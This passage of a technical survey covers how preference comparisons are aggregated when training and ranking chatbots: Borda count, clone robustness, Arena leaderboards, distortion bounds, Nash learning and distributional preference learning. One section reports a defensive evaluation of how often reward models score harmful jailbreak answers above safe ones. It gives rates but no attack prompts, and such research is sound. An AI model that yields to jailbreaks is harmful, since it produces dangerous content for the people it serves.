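The extra option can even be an answer that the trained chatbot will almost never give. Gölz and colleagues construct such a case, which these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 3% of people value $b$ at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while 97% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0. People choose with little noise, so they pick the answer they value more 99.3% of the time when the values differ by 1. Answer $a$ has an expected utility of 0.194, against 0.03 for $b$, and wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (3.6% against 3.2%), because the few people who like $b$ strongly prefer it to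 $c$. If more than about 98% of the sampled answers are $c$, the model ranks $b$ above $a$.

This does little harm if the chatbot can give $c$, which is the best answer and also ranks first. It does harm when training has to keep the chatbot close to a reference model that almost never gives $c$. Training then mostly moves probability from $a$ to $b$. The construction relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the two match.

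### The electric-car survey

Shirali and colleagues also changed the mix for the Pew question about electric vehicles. The survey contains no pairwise comparisons, so they calculated win rates from the utilities they inferred for each political group. An answer's utility was the logarithm of the share of the group that chose it, plus a constant. If 30% of a group chose one answer and 10% chose another, the utilities differ by $\ln 3$, and a simulated member of that group prefers the more popular answer 75% of the time. They averaged these probabilities over the groups, with weights of 45% for Republicans, 48% for Democrats and 7% for everyone else.

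When all answers were equally common as opponents, "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues then shifted a fifth of the probability from some opponents to others (a total variation distance of 0.2), and a different answer came first. Average utility doesn't depend on how common each opponent is, so "Not at all likely" still had the highest average utility.

They call the altered distribution slightly different, but a fifth of the probability is a lot when each of four equally common answers has a share of only 0.25. They also chose the question as an example of a discrepancy, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary change in sampling would change a winner. Because Borda counts are linear in this distribution, a linear program can find the smallest change that makes two options swap places. This method may be more useful than the example, since a developer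 with reliable win rates could use it to check how secure a ranking is.

### Near-duplicate options

A developer can unintentionally change the mix of options by including several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues argue that this is likely with language models, whose answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas in many wordings. The number of wordings in the dataset then depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers as on what people want.

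In the three-option example, $b$ ranks first when all options are equally common. If the developer adds two copies of $b$, the share of $c$ falls from one third to one fifth, and $a$ takes first place. The copies lower $b$'s rank because $b$ only ties with them, whereas it wins 90% of its comparisons with $c$. Adding two copies of $c$ instead would increase $b$'s lead.

Voting theorists say that a rule is independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome, and they have long known that Borda count fails this test. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models, where copies are rarely exact. They represent each option as a point in space, so that similar options are close together. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set of options and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon>0$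 such that adding a new option within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two effects:

- The new option and its near-copy get scores within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing option's score changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the dataset has the population's true win rates both before and after the addition, so sampling error plays no part.

The standard Bradley-Terry fit fails because a near-copy counts as a whole extra opponent, however similar it is. If there are $n$ equally common options and the developer adds an exact copy of $c$, the Borda count of $a$ changes by

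$$\frac{p(a,c)-BC(a)}{n+1}.$$

A near-copy changes it by almost the same amount, and the change doesn't shrink to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The change gets smaller as the number of options grows, so a single copy matters much less among a hundred options than among three.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving crowded options less weight. They first choose a space of possible options. The weight $w(a)$ is the share of that space that lies closer to $a$ than to any other option in the dataset. The weighted fit then minimizes

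$$-\sum_{a\neq b} w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a,b)\log\sigma\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,v(a)^2.$$

The scores rank options by a Borda count in which each opponent $b$ has weight $w(b)$, by the same argument as for the Borda theorem. In effect, the weights replace the dataset's mix of opponents with one spread evenly over the chosen space.

For example, suppose the space is a unit square with options at three corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last option at $(0.9,1)$ changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the copy has a weight of 0.395. Most of the last option's weight moves to the copy, but this matters little because people judge the two almost identically. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the original 0.375.

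Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person's utility changes gradually with an option's position and people choose with logistic noise. Without this noise, people would always pick the better option, so a trivial flaw that everyone noticed could make one version lose every comparison with its near-copy. The better version's win rate would then jump from 50% to 100% however close the two were, and the weighted fit would give them clearly different scores.

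Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers compared an original dataset with one that also contained near-copies of descriptions. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but adding the near-copies put those about art first. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. The method worked even though each description appeared in only one comparison, which doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. But the researchers note that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic, and that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

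The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates, but has to decide when two answers count as close. Measures based on wording could place "this drug is safe in pregnancy" next to "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy", although people would judge them very differently. Changing the measure also changes the weights, and possibly the ranking. Robustness to copies also does not recover strength of preference. If the three options in the earlier example had equal weights, the weighted fit would still rank $b$ above $a$.

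### Chatbot leaderboards

On a public leaderboard such as Arena's, the options are AI models, and the hidden context includes the user and what they asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists unbiased sampling of comparisons among the assumptions behind Arena's Bradley-Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues were concerned that Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often, because in their theory the ranking can be very sensitive to which pairs users see. Uneven sampling can change the order of the models when context is hidden, whereas it would only make some scores less precise if a single Bradley-Terry model fitted everyone's votes.

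Arena still samples unevenly, but it now tries to correct for this. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, but Arena raises that chance for new or leading models. Every battle must include at least one public model, so unreleased models never face each other. Arena states that it reweights the votes so that scores remain unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, describes the reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

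"Unbiased" here can only mean unbiased for a particular mix of opponents. Weighting every pair of listed models equally removes the effect of the sampling schedule, so the scores follow the Borda count against the whole list. The ranking still depends on which models are listed, and the weighting doesn't necessarily bring it closer to expected utility. In the three-option example, if $c$ made up a fifth of the sample, the unweighted fit would put $a$ first, in agreement with the ratings, but reweighting to equal shares would put $b$ first.

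Arena adds new models almost daily and may retire a model from battles when a newer one in the same series arrives, which limits near-copies. The mix of prompts changes too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that votes from some direct chats would count towards the leaderboards, which brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena also found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the chat, so it added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both. Unlike the choice of opponents, the change in prompts alters the distribution of hidden contexts, so it would affect average ratings as well.

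*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on near-copies in a real leaderboard, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Votes between related models were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted. Related models also tied more often.

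One explanation is that users' tastes affect two similar models in the same way and cancel when the two are compared, so small differences in quality decide the vote. Bakshi and colleagues note that the Arena data can't separate this explanation from another, that users notice small differences more easily when two answers are alike. Either way, a slightly improved version beats its predecessor more often than its results against other models would suggest, so keeping the predecessor on the list raises the new version's score.

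The effect on the ranking seems to be small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for similarity between models, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. Related models made up only 185 of the 2,650 pairs in their main test, which probably helps explain this. The formula for an added copy also gives a small effect. If a model averages 50% on a list of 129 equally weighted models, adding an opponent that it beats 65% of the time raises its Borda count by only about 0.1 percentage points. That could reorder models that are nearly tied, but moving a model far up or down would take many such additions or a large change in the kinds of model on the list. The correction covers only similarity between models, so the result doesn't show how the order would change with a very different set of opponents.

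## Can any method recover average utility from comparisons alone?

No algorithm can recover the ranking by expected utility for every population, even with unlimited comparisons. The problem is therefore not specific to the Bradley-Terry model, which is only one way to turn win rates into a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility with two options and two possible worlds. Option $a$ is worth 0 to everyone in both worlds, while option $b$ divides people into two equal groups.

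| | Utility of $b$ to one half | Utility of $b$ to the other half | Expected utility of $b$ | Win rate of $b$ against $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| World 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The correct ranking puts $b$ first in World 1 and $a$ first in World 2. But the comparisons have the same distribution in both worlds, so with unlimited data a deterministic algorithm gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. An algorithm that picks the order at random is right at most half the time in at least one of the worlds.

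In this proof, people choose without error, which makes the problem especially hard. Even a full record of who chose what would not distinguish the two worlds, because someone who values $b$ at 3 makes the same choices as someone who values it at 1.

### Noisy choices don't remove the problem

Noise in one person's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one option, because the strength of the preference affects how often they choose it. If the person follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares $a$ and $b$ many times, choosing $b$ 73% of the time means that $b$ is worth 1 more to them than $a$, and choosing it 95% of the time means about 3 more. This inference can fail when the data mix many people's choices.

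Procaccia and colleagues show this for two options and two equally common groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. In one population, everyone values $b$ at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ more than $a$, so $b$ wins two-thirds of the time. In another, half the people value $b$ at 6.9 more than $a$ and the other half value it at 0.69 less. The first half nearly always chooses $b$ and the other half chooses it about a third of the time, so $b$ again wins two-thirds of the time overall. The average gap in utility is 0.69 in the first population and 3.1 in the second. Strengthening the first half's preference for $b$ increases this average without limit, and a tiny adjustment to the other half's preference keeps the win rate the same. Any gap an algorithm outputs is therefore arbitrarily far from the truth for some population.

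The same example shows that win rates can't measure disagreement, because a population in which everyone agrees produces the same data as one in which people differ sharply. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that the usual kind of estimator, which minimizes a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons, cannot consistently estimate how much the utility gap varies between people.

In both of Procaccia and colleagues' populations, $b$ still has the higher expected utility. With logistic noise, two equally common groups can never make the option with lower expected utility win most comparisons, because the logistic curve is symmetric, but groups of unequal size can. In the earlier example of the offensive answer, $b$ wins 56% of comparisons although its expected utility is 0.6 lower than that of $a$. The win rate would be the same if everyone valued $b$ 0.24 more than $a$, and in that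 case $b$ should come first.

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every continuous link function and to algorithms that, given enough comparisons, only have to output the right ranking slightly more often than random guessing would. They allow the number of comparisons needed to depend on the options' expected utilities, but not on how utilities are spread across people.

One of their proofs works by diluting the population. We multiply everyone's utilities by 100, then add indifferent people until they make up 99% of the total. The expected utilities stay the same, but almost all the answers are now coin flips. If everyone originally valued $b$ at 1 more than $a$, its win rate falls from 73% to 50.5%. A larger multiplier, with more indifferent people to match, brings the win rate as close to 50% as we like, so for any fixed number of comparisons the data eventually look like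 coin flips. This works for a population with any ranking of the $n$ options. An algorithm that always found the right ranking with probability above $1/n!$ would therefore have to output each of the $n!$ rankings with probability above $1/n!$ when given coin flips, which is impossible because these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

This proof needs utilities without an upper limit, because a limit would eventually stop the multiplication. The linear link recovers the ranking by expected utility, but it is not a counterexample because it needs bounded differences in utility. Halpern and colleagues state the general rule that unless the link is linear, populations with the same win rates can have different average utilities.

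### The worst-case loss

An algorithm that sometimes gets the order wrong may still choose something nearly as good as the best option. Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the choice can be by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest expected utility of any option}}{\text{expected utility of the option the method chooses}}$$

over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of what was possible. If the method chooses at random, the denominator is an average over its choices.

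The ratio makes sense only if utilities have a fixed zero and can't be negative, so the model puts every utility between 0 and 1. A person in context $z$ chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(a,z)-u(b,z))\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how decisive people are. At $\beta=5$, someone chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, but an advantage of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option only to 62%.

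The main step in the analysis replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $t=\beta(u(a,z)-u(b,z))$, which lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is $\tfrac14$. For positive $t$, it lies below the straight line through its midpoint with that slope. For negative $t$, it lies below the line joining its points at $-\beta$ and 0, which has the smaller slope

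$$\ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

Since utilities are never negative, a single inequality covers both cases:

$$\sigma(t)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,u(a,z)-\ell\,u(b,z)\right).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over hidden contexts simply replaces them with expected utilities:

$$p(a,b)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(a)-\ell\,\bar u(b)\right).$$

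If $a$ wins at least half its comparisons with $b$, the left-hand side is not negative, and therefore

$$\bar u(b)\le R\,\bar u(a), \qquad R=\frac{1/4}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

An option that ties with or beats the best option in comparisons therefore has at least $1/R$ of the best option's expected utility. $R$ is the ratio of the two slopes, so it measures how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. It is close to 1 when people's choices are very noisy and grows roughly as $\beta/2$ when they are decisive.

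### Why no rule can do better than R

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $R$. At $\beta=5$, $R$ is about 2.5, and the following population nearly reaches it: about 2.5% of people value option $a$ at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 97.5% value $a$ at 0 and every other option at 0.01.

People in the small group almost always choose $a$. People in the large group choose it 48.75% of the time because they are nearly indifferent. Overall, $a$ therefore wins exactly half its comparisons with each other option, and the other options also split evenly among themselves. Yet $a$ has an expected utility of about 0.025, while each of the others has slightly less than 0.01.

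Every comparison is now a fair coin flip, so the data would look the same if any other option had been the special one. With $m$ options, any rule must choose at least one of them with probability at most $1/m$, and that option could be $a$. If $m$ is large, the rule then almost always picks an ordinary option. The ratio approaches $R$ as $m$ grows and the 0.01 is replaced by values closer to zero.

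Procaccia and colleagues note that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models can become identifiable when there are enough options. But the coin-flip population has only two groups and stays unidentifiable no matter how many options there are.

If each person makes two or more comparisons, an elaborate rule could detect that the same people keep choosing $a$. The next section covers what such linked answers can reveal. The lower bound then applies only to rules that give a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses a majority vote against every other option, a probability of at most $1/m$. Borda count is one such rule. A slight increase in the value of the ordinary options makes $a$ a Condorcet loser, so these rules choose it with probability at most $1/m$ even though it is still the best option.

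### How much Borda count can lose

Borda count does worse than $R$ because it judges options by their results against a whole field of opponents. Let $w$ be the option with the highest Borda count, $s$ the option with the highest expected utility, and $\bar u(q)$ the average expected utility of the opponents, weighted by how often they appear. The average Borda count is one half, so $w$ wins at least half its comparisons against the field. By the inequality above,

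$$\bar u(q)\le R\,\bar u(w).$$

The Borda count of $w$ is also at least that of $s$. Using the upper straight line for $w$ and the matching lower line for $s$ gives

$$\bar u(s)\le R\,\bar u(w)+(R-1)\,\bar u(q)\le R^2\,\bar u(w).$$

The distortion of Borda count is therefore at most $R^2$. The exact worst case is unknown, but Gölz and colleagues also derive a lower bound. For very decisive people, this bound approaches $\beta$, which is about twice $R$. Their formulas give the following values.

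| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing 1 over 0 | Best possible distortion, $R$ | Borda count, at least | Borda count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

The lower bound for Borda count comes from a population like this one, with the numbers rounded and $\beta=5$.

| Share of people | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
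|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected utility | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.010 |

Option $a$ narrowly beats both $b$ and $c$. Option $c$ beats $b$ by a slightly larger margin than $a$ does, so $c$ has the highest Borda count if 99% of the sampled answers are $b$ and 0.5% each are $a$ and $c$. The best option is 3.4 times as good as $c$. Detecting the difference between the top two Borda counts would take well over a hundred million comparisons, so the example shows what can't be ruled out in theory but is little evidence about typical losses.

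Adding 1 to each utility and dividing by 11 fits the grant example into this model. Explaining the grant then has an expected utility of 0.20, and leaving it out has 0.09. At $\beta=5$, Borda count puts all three options in the right order, because high-income students care so little that they choose almost at random. At $\beta=20$, it ranks leaving the grant out first, and the loss is a factor of 2.2, far below Borda count's theoretical limit of 100.

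This dependence on $\beta$ is the main reason for caution about the guarantees. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, assuming that people choose the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time. The best possible distortion is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But the model also implies that people with little at stake choose almost at random. If high-income students chose to leave the grant out 95% of the time, $\beta$ would have to be about 32, and $R$ would be about 16. People may well choose consistently even on small matters, such as whether they like bullet points, and then we can infer much less from their choices about how much they care.

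### The contrast with noiseless votes

Classical voting theory assumes noiseless rankings, under which the distortion of Borda count has no upper limit, even if everyone's utilities have to add up to 1. Suppose three equal groups rank four options as follows: $a,b,c,d$; $c,b,d,a$; and $d,b,a,c$. Everyone ranks $b$ second, and it has the highest Borda count. But if people value everything except their first choice at almost nothing, $b$ is worth almost nothing to anyone, while each of the other options is worth about 1 to a third of the population. The ratio of any other option's average utility to that of $b$ grows without limit as the value of second place shrinks.

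At $\beta=5$ in the noisy model, the same people would choose almost at random between $b$ and the other options they don't care about. Each of the other three options would then beat $b$ about 66% of the time, and $b$ would come last.

The noiseless setting is hard for other rules too. Gölz and colleagues recall that distortion grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options for any deterministic rule, and at least as fast as the square root for any randomized rule. With Bradley-Terry noise, by contrast, the limits of $R$ and $R^2$ hold for any number of options. Plurality has the best classical guarantee of any deterministic rule, although it counts only first choices and social choice theorists mostly reject it. Gölz and colleagues see such results as a reason to doubt that noiseless distortion is a good guide to choosing a voting rule.

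### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some rules do achieve a distortion of $R$. If one option wins at least half its comparisons with every other option, choosing it is enough, because it then at least ties with the best option. Majority cycles can prevent any option from doing this, but a random choice among options always can. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution $\pi$ over options that wins at least half the time, on average, against every option:

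$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a,b)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every } b.$$

Halpern and colleagues credit the idea of maximal lotteries to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn. A maximal lottery always exists because it is an optimal random strategy in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option wins the comparison gets the point. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play optimally. An optimal strategy therefore wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. When $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, all by the same margin, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. When one option beats all the others, it gets all the probability.

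A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against the best option $s$, so the straight-line inequality gives $\bar u(s)\le R\,\bar u(\pi)$, which means the distortion is at most $R$. This proof compares the lottery directly with the best option, so it loses only one factor of $R$. The proof for Borda count compared the winner with the field and then the field with the best option, and lost a factor of $R$ each time. A maximal lottery also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as there are enough comparisons to estimate every win rate. In the table above, it chooses $a$, the best option, however common $b$ is.

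Despite its optimal worst case, the maximal lottery does no better than Borda count in some populations and worse in others. In the grant example with noiseless choices, leaving the grant out beats both alternatives, so the maximal lottery chooses it, as Borda count does. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the options $a,b,c$ and 40% rank them $b,c,a$, the maximal lottery chooses $a$ and Borda count chooses $b$. If the majority only slightly prefers $a$ to $b$ and the minority strongly prefers $b$, then $b$ has the higher expected utility.

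*Nash learning from human feedback*, a training method proposed by Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to chatbots. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, rather than one that scores each answer, and looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half the time against any rival chatbot's. Training approximates this through self-play, in which the chatbot competes against versions of itself.

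Nash learning can also keep the trained chatbot within a set distance of a reference model, by holding its rivals to the same limit. The trained chatbot then wins at least half the time against every chatbot within that distance, including the one with the highest average utility, so the same proof applies. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is still at most $R$, whatever the reference model, the distance limit or the mix of comparisons. Distortion is now measured against the best chatbot within the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover utility lost because the limit is too strict.

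The theory treats one prompt at a time and needs a good estimate of the win rate for every pair of answers. In the finite-sample bound, halving the share of the rarest answer can quadruple the number of comparisons needed. A chatbot has too many possible answers to estimate every win rate directly, so it has to rely on a learned preference model that generalizes to new pairs. The guarantee does not account for that model's errors.

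### When training must stay near a reference model

Reward-based training can do much worse than Nash learning under the same limit. Without a limit, it puts all the probability on the option with the highest Borda count, so its distortion is at most $R^2$. With a limit, it may have to choose among options that the reward model ranks badly, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

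The construction extends the earlier example in which nearly all the sampled answers are $c$, which the reference model almost never gives. Almost everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\beta$ and $b$ at 0, while a tiny group values $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. The reference model gives $a$ and $b$ equally often.

At $\beta=10$, the tiny group can be as small as 0.045% of people. Both $a$ and $b$ lose almost every comparison with $c$, and the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so the majority's preference for $a$ over $b$ barely affects how often each beats $c$. The tiny group is then enough to put $b$ ahead, with $b$ beating $c$ in 0.050% of comparisons and $a$ beating $c$ in 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores $b$ higher, although $a$ would beat $b$ in 73% of direct comparisons and has 220 times the expected utility.

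As before, the mistake does harm only because the chatbot can't switch to $c$. Giving $c$ noticeably more often would require a large KL divergence, while a KL limit of $\ln 2$ allows a change from an even split between $a$ and $b$ to always giving one of them. Reward-based training therefore produces a chatbot that nearly always gives $b$, when it could nearly always have given $a$. Giving $a$ would have yielded about 3 times the expected utility at $\beta=5$, 220 times at $\beta=10$ and 22,000 times at $\beta=15$. DPO produces the same chatbot, so it has the same problem. Nash learning avoids it because the rivals also can't give $c$ very often, so the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$ decides the result.

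The mismatch between the dataset and the reference model has to be extreme. At $\beta=10$, more than 99.9% of the sampled answers must be $c$. A developer who samples the answers for comparison from the reference model avoids this mismatch, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers might create a milder version. When the two distributions match, the only known lower bound on the distortion is the one for Borda count, and nobody has proved an upper bound. If the two answers in each pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of reward-based training can be unlimited even at a fixed $\beta$, but the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

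## What extra information reveals the hidden context or recovers the average?

Since anonymous comparisons alone can't generally identify the ranking by expected utility, a developer who wants that ranking needs extra information, such as which answers came from the same person or how strongly people feel. Distributional preference learning, which needs the least, uses ordinary comparisons and is mainly meant to show where hidden context matters.

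### A distribution for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method in 2023. The model gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of one score. It treats a comparison as a contest between two independent draws, one from each option's distribution, and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. One version uses normal distributions with mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$. The gap between the two draws then has variance $s^2=\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2$, and the loss when $a$ beats $b$ is

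$$-\log\Phi\big((\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b))/s\big).$$

The other version gives each option a histogram over evenly spaced utility values. The predicted chance that $a$ wins is the probability that a value sampled from its histogram is higher than one sampled from the other option's, plus half the probability that the two values are equal.

An option whose win rate is about the same against strong and weak opponents gets a wide distribution. In the synthetic experiment with options from 0 to 1, the method correctly found high variance above 0.8, where utility depended on the hidden context. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow a measure from regression:

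$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between options. The rest is attributed to hidden context.

In a test on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the version with normal distributions gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The version with histograms gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the mixture without information about which criterion each label used. But the same helpfulness labels scored 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, so a single value of $r^2$ means little without another dataset to compare it with.

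The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also checked how often the model scored the more helpful answer higher on ordinary prompts.

| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
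|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distributions | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distributions, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, histograms | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, histograms, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the utility that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. A helpful but harmful answer has some very low utilities in its distribution, so ranking by this quantile penalises it. In the histogram version, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. The standard model's rate was 25.1%, so the improvement over it is smaller, and it comes with a drop of two percentage points in accuracy on helpfulness. The jailbreak prompts date from 2023, and the test measured the reward model's scores,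 not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

None of this recovers expected utility. In the normal version, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half its comparisons, so a model that matches the win rates closely ranks every pair as the majority does. Its top-ranked option is therefore leaving the grant out. In the earlier three-option example, where $a$ beats both rivals 60% of the time, the model can get as close as we like to the win rates by making the variance of $a$ very large, and it then ranks $a$ first. That ranking is correct for the original payoff of 10 but would be wrong for a payoff of 4, which gives the same win rates.

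Histograms can represent skewed distributions, but comparisons don't determine their shape. Raising an option's highest values changes its mean but not any win rate, as long as no other option has values between the old and new ones. Ranking by a low quantile doesn't help either, because it is designed to depart from the average. Even with the true distributions, this ranking would put explaining the grant last, since most students would rather not read about it.

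### Two answers from the same person

The next remedy requires only that the developer record which answers came from the same annotator. Linking answers this way can distinguish populations that look identical from single answers. In an earlier example, a united population and a divided one both chose $b$ over $a$ two-thirds of the time. If each person compares the options twice, with independent noise each time, 44% of people choose $b$ both times in the united population and 55% in the divided one.

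Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Let $D=u(a,z)-u(b,z)$, with mean $\bar D$ and variance $V$ across people. If everyone chooses with logistic noise, expanding the logistic function around $\bar D$ gives

$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(D)]\approx\sigma(\bar D)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar D)\,V.$$

Standard training in effect keeps only the first term. Adding the second requires an estimate of $V$, which comes from the linked answers. If $J$ is the probability that one person would choose $a$ on two separate occasions, then $J-p(a,b)^2$ is the variance in people's chances of choosing $a$. Dividing by $\sigma'(\bar D)^2$ turns this into an approximate variance in utility:

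$$V\approx\frac{J-p(a,b)^2}{\sigma'(\bar D)^2}.$$

Annotators don't have to repeat the same comparison, because a model can learn to predict any two answers from one person, and the developer can then apply it to the same pair twice. The method assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's utilities. An annotator who remembers an earlier choice and sticks to it would make the population look more divided than it is.

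The correction is also limited for a single pair. The approximation can be rearranged as

$$p(a,b)-\tfrac12\approx\big(\sigma(\bar D)-\tfrac12\big)\big(1-V\sigma'(\bar D)\big).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is never more than ¼, so if $V$ is below 4, the right-hand side has the same sign as $\bar D$. The corrected fit then still ranks the pair as the majority does, because the mean and the majority favor different options only when the distribution of $D$ is skewed, and a variance doesn't measure skew. With more than two options, the correction can change the ranking because it stretches some gaps more than others.

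In the simulation with 40 answers in a circle, the corrected version of DPO favoured the answers with the highest average utility instead of the compromise. Making the correction stronger than the theory suggests increased these answers' advantage. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in this simulation.

They also considered much richer data, in which one person of every type judges every pair. Suppose there are $k$ equally common types, whose utility differences are $D_1,\dots,D_k$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$, the odds that a unanimous panel has chosen $a$ are

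$$\prod_{i=1}^k\frac{\sigma(D_i)}{\sigma(-D_i)}=e^{D_1+\dots+D_k}=e^{k\bar D}.$$

A developer can therefore keep only the unanimous panels and estimate the average difference from them. In the earlier example of an offensive answer, a panel would have nine people who slightly prefer $b$ and one who finds it offensive. Unanimous panels choose $a$ about 400 times as often as $b$, which ranks the answers correctly, but only about one panel in 6,400 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the chatbot directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree.

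Shirali and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models agreed with the true average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew each panel's answers until they were unanimous, so these figures don't account for the extra answers that were collected and discarded. Shirali and colleagues suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

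### When a few comparisons per person are enough

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, get much stronger results by assuming more about utilities. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and each person by a list of weights $\theta$, so that the person's utility for the answer is $\theta\cdot\phi$. Every person's weights have length $\|\theta\|=1$. If $q$ is the first answer's features minus the second's, a person prefers the first answer when $\theta\cdot q$ is positive.

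Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies average utility. Suppose the developer chooses the direction of $q$ uniformly at random. For a person with weights $\theta$, symmetry gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q\ge 0\}\,q\big]=c\,\theta,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends only on the number of features. Any part of $q$ at right angles to $\theta$ is equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero. Averaging over people as well gives $c\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, and the average weights determine the expected utility of every answer.

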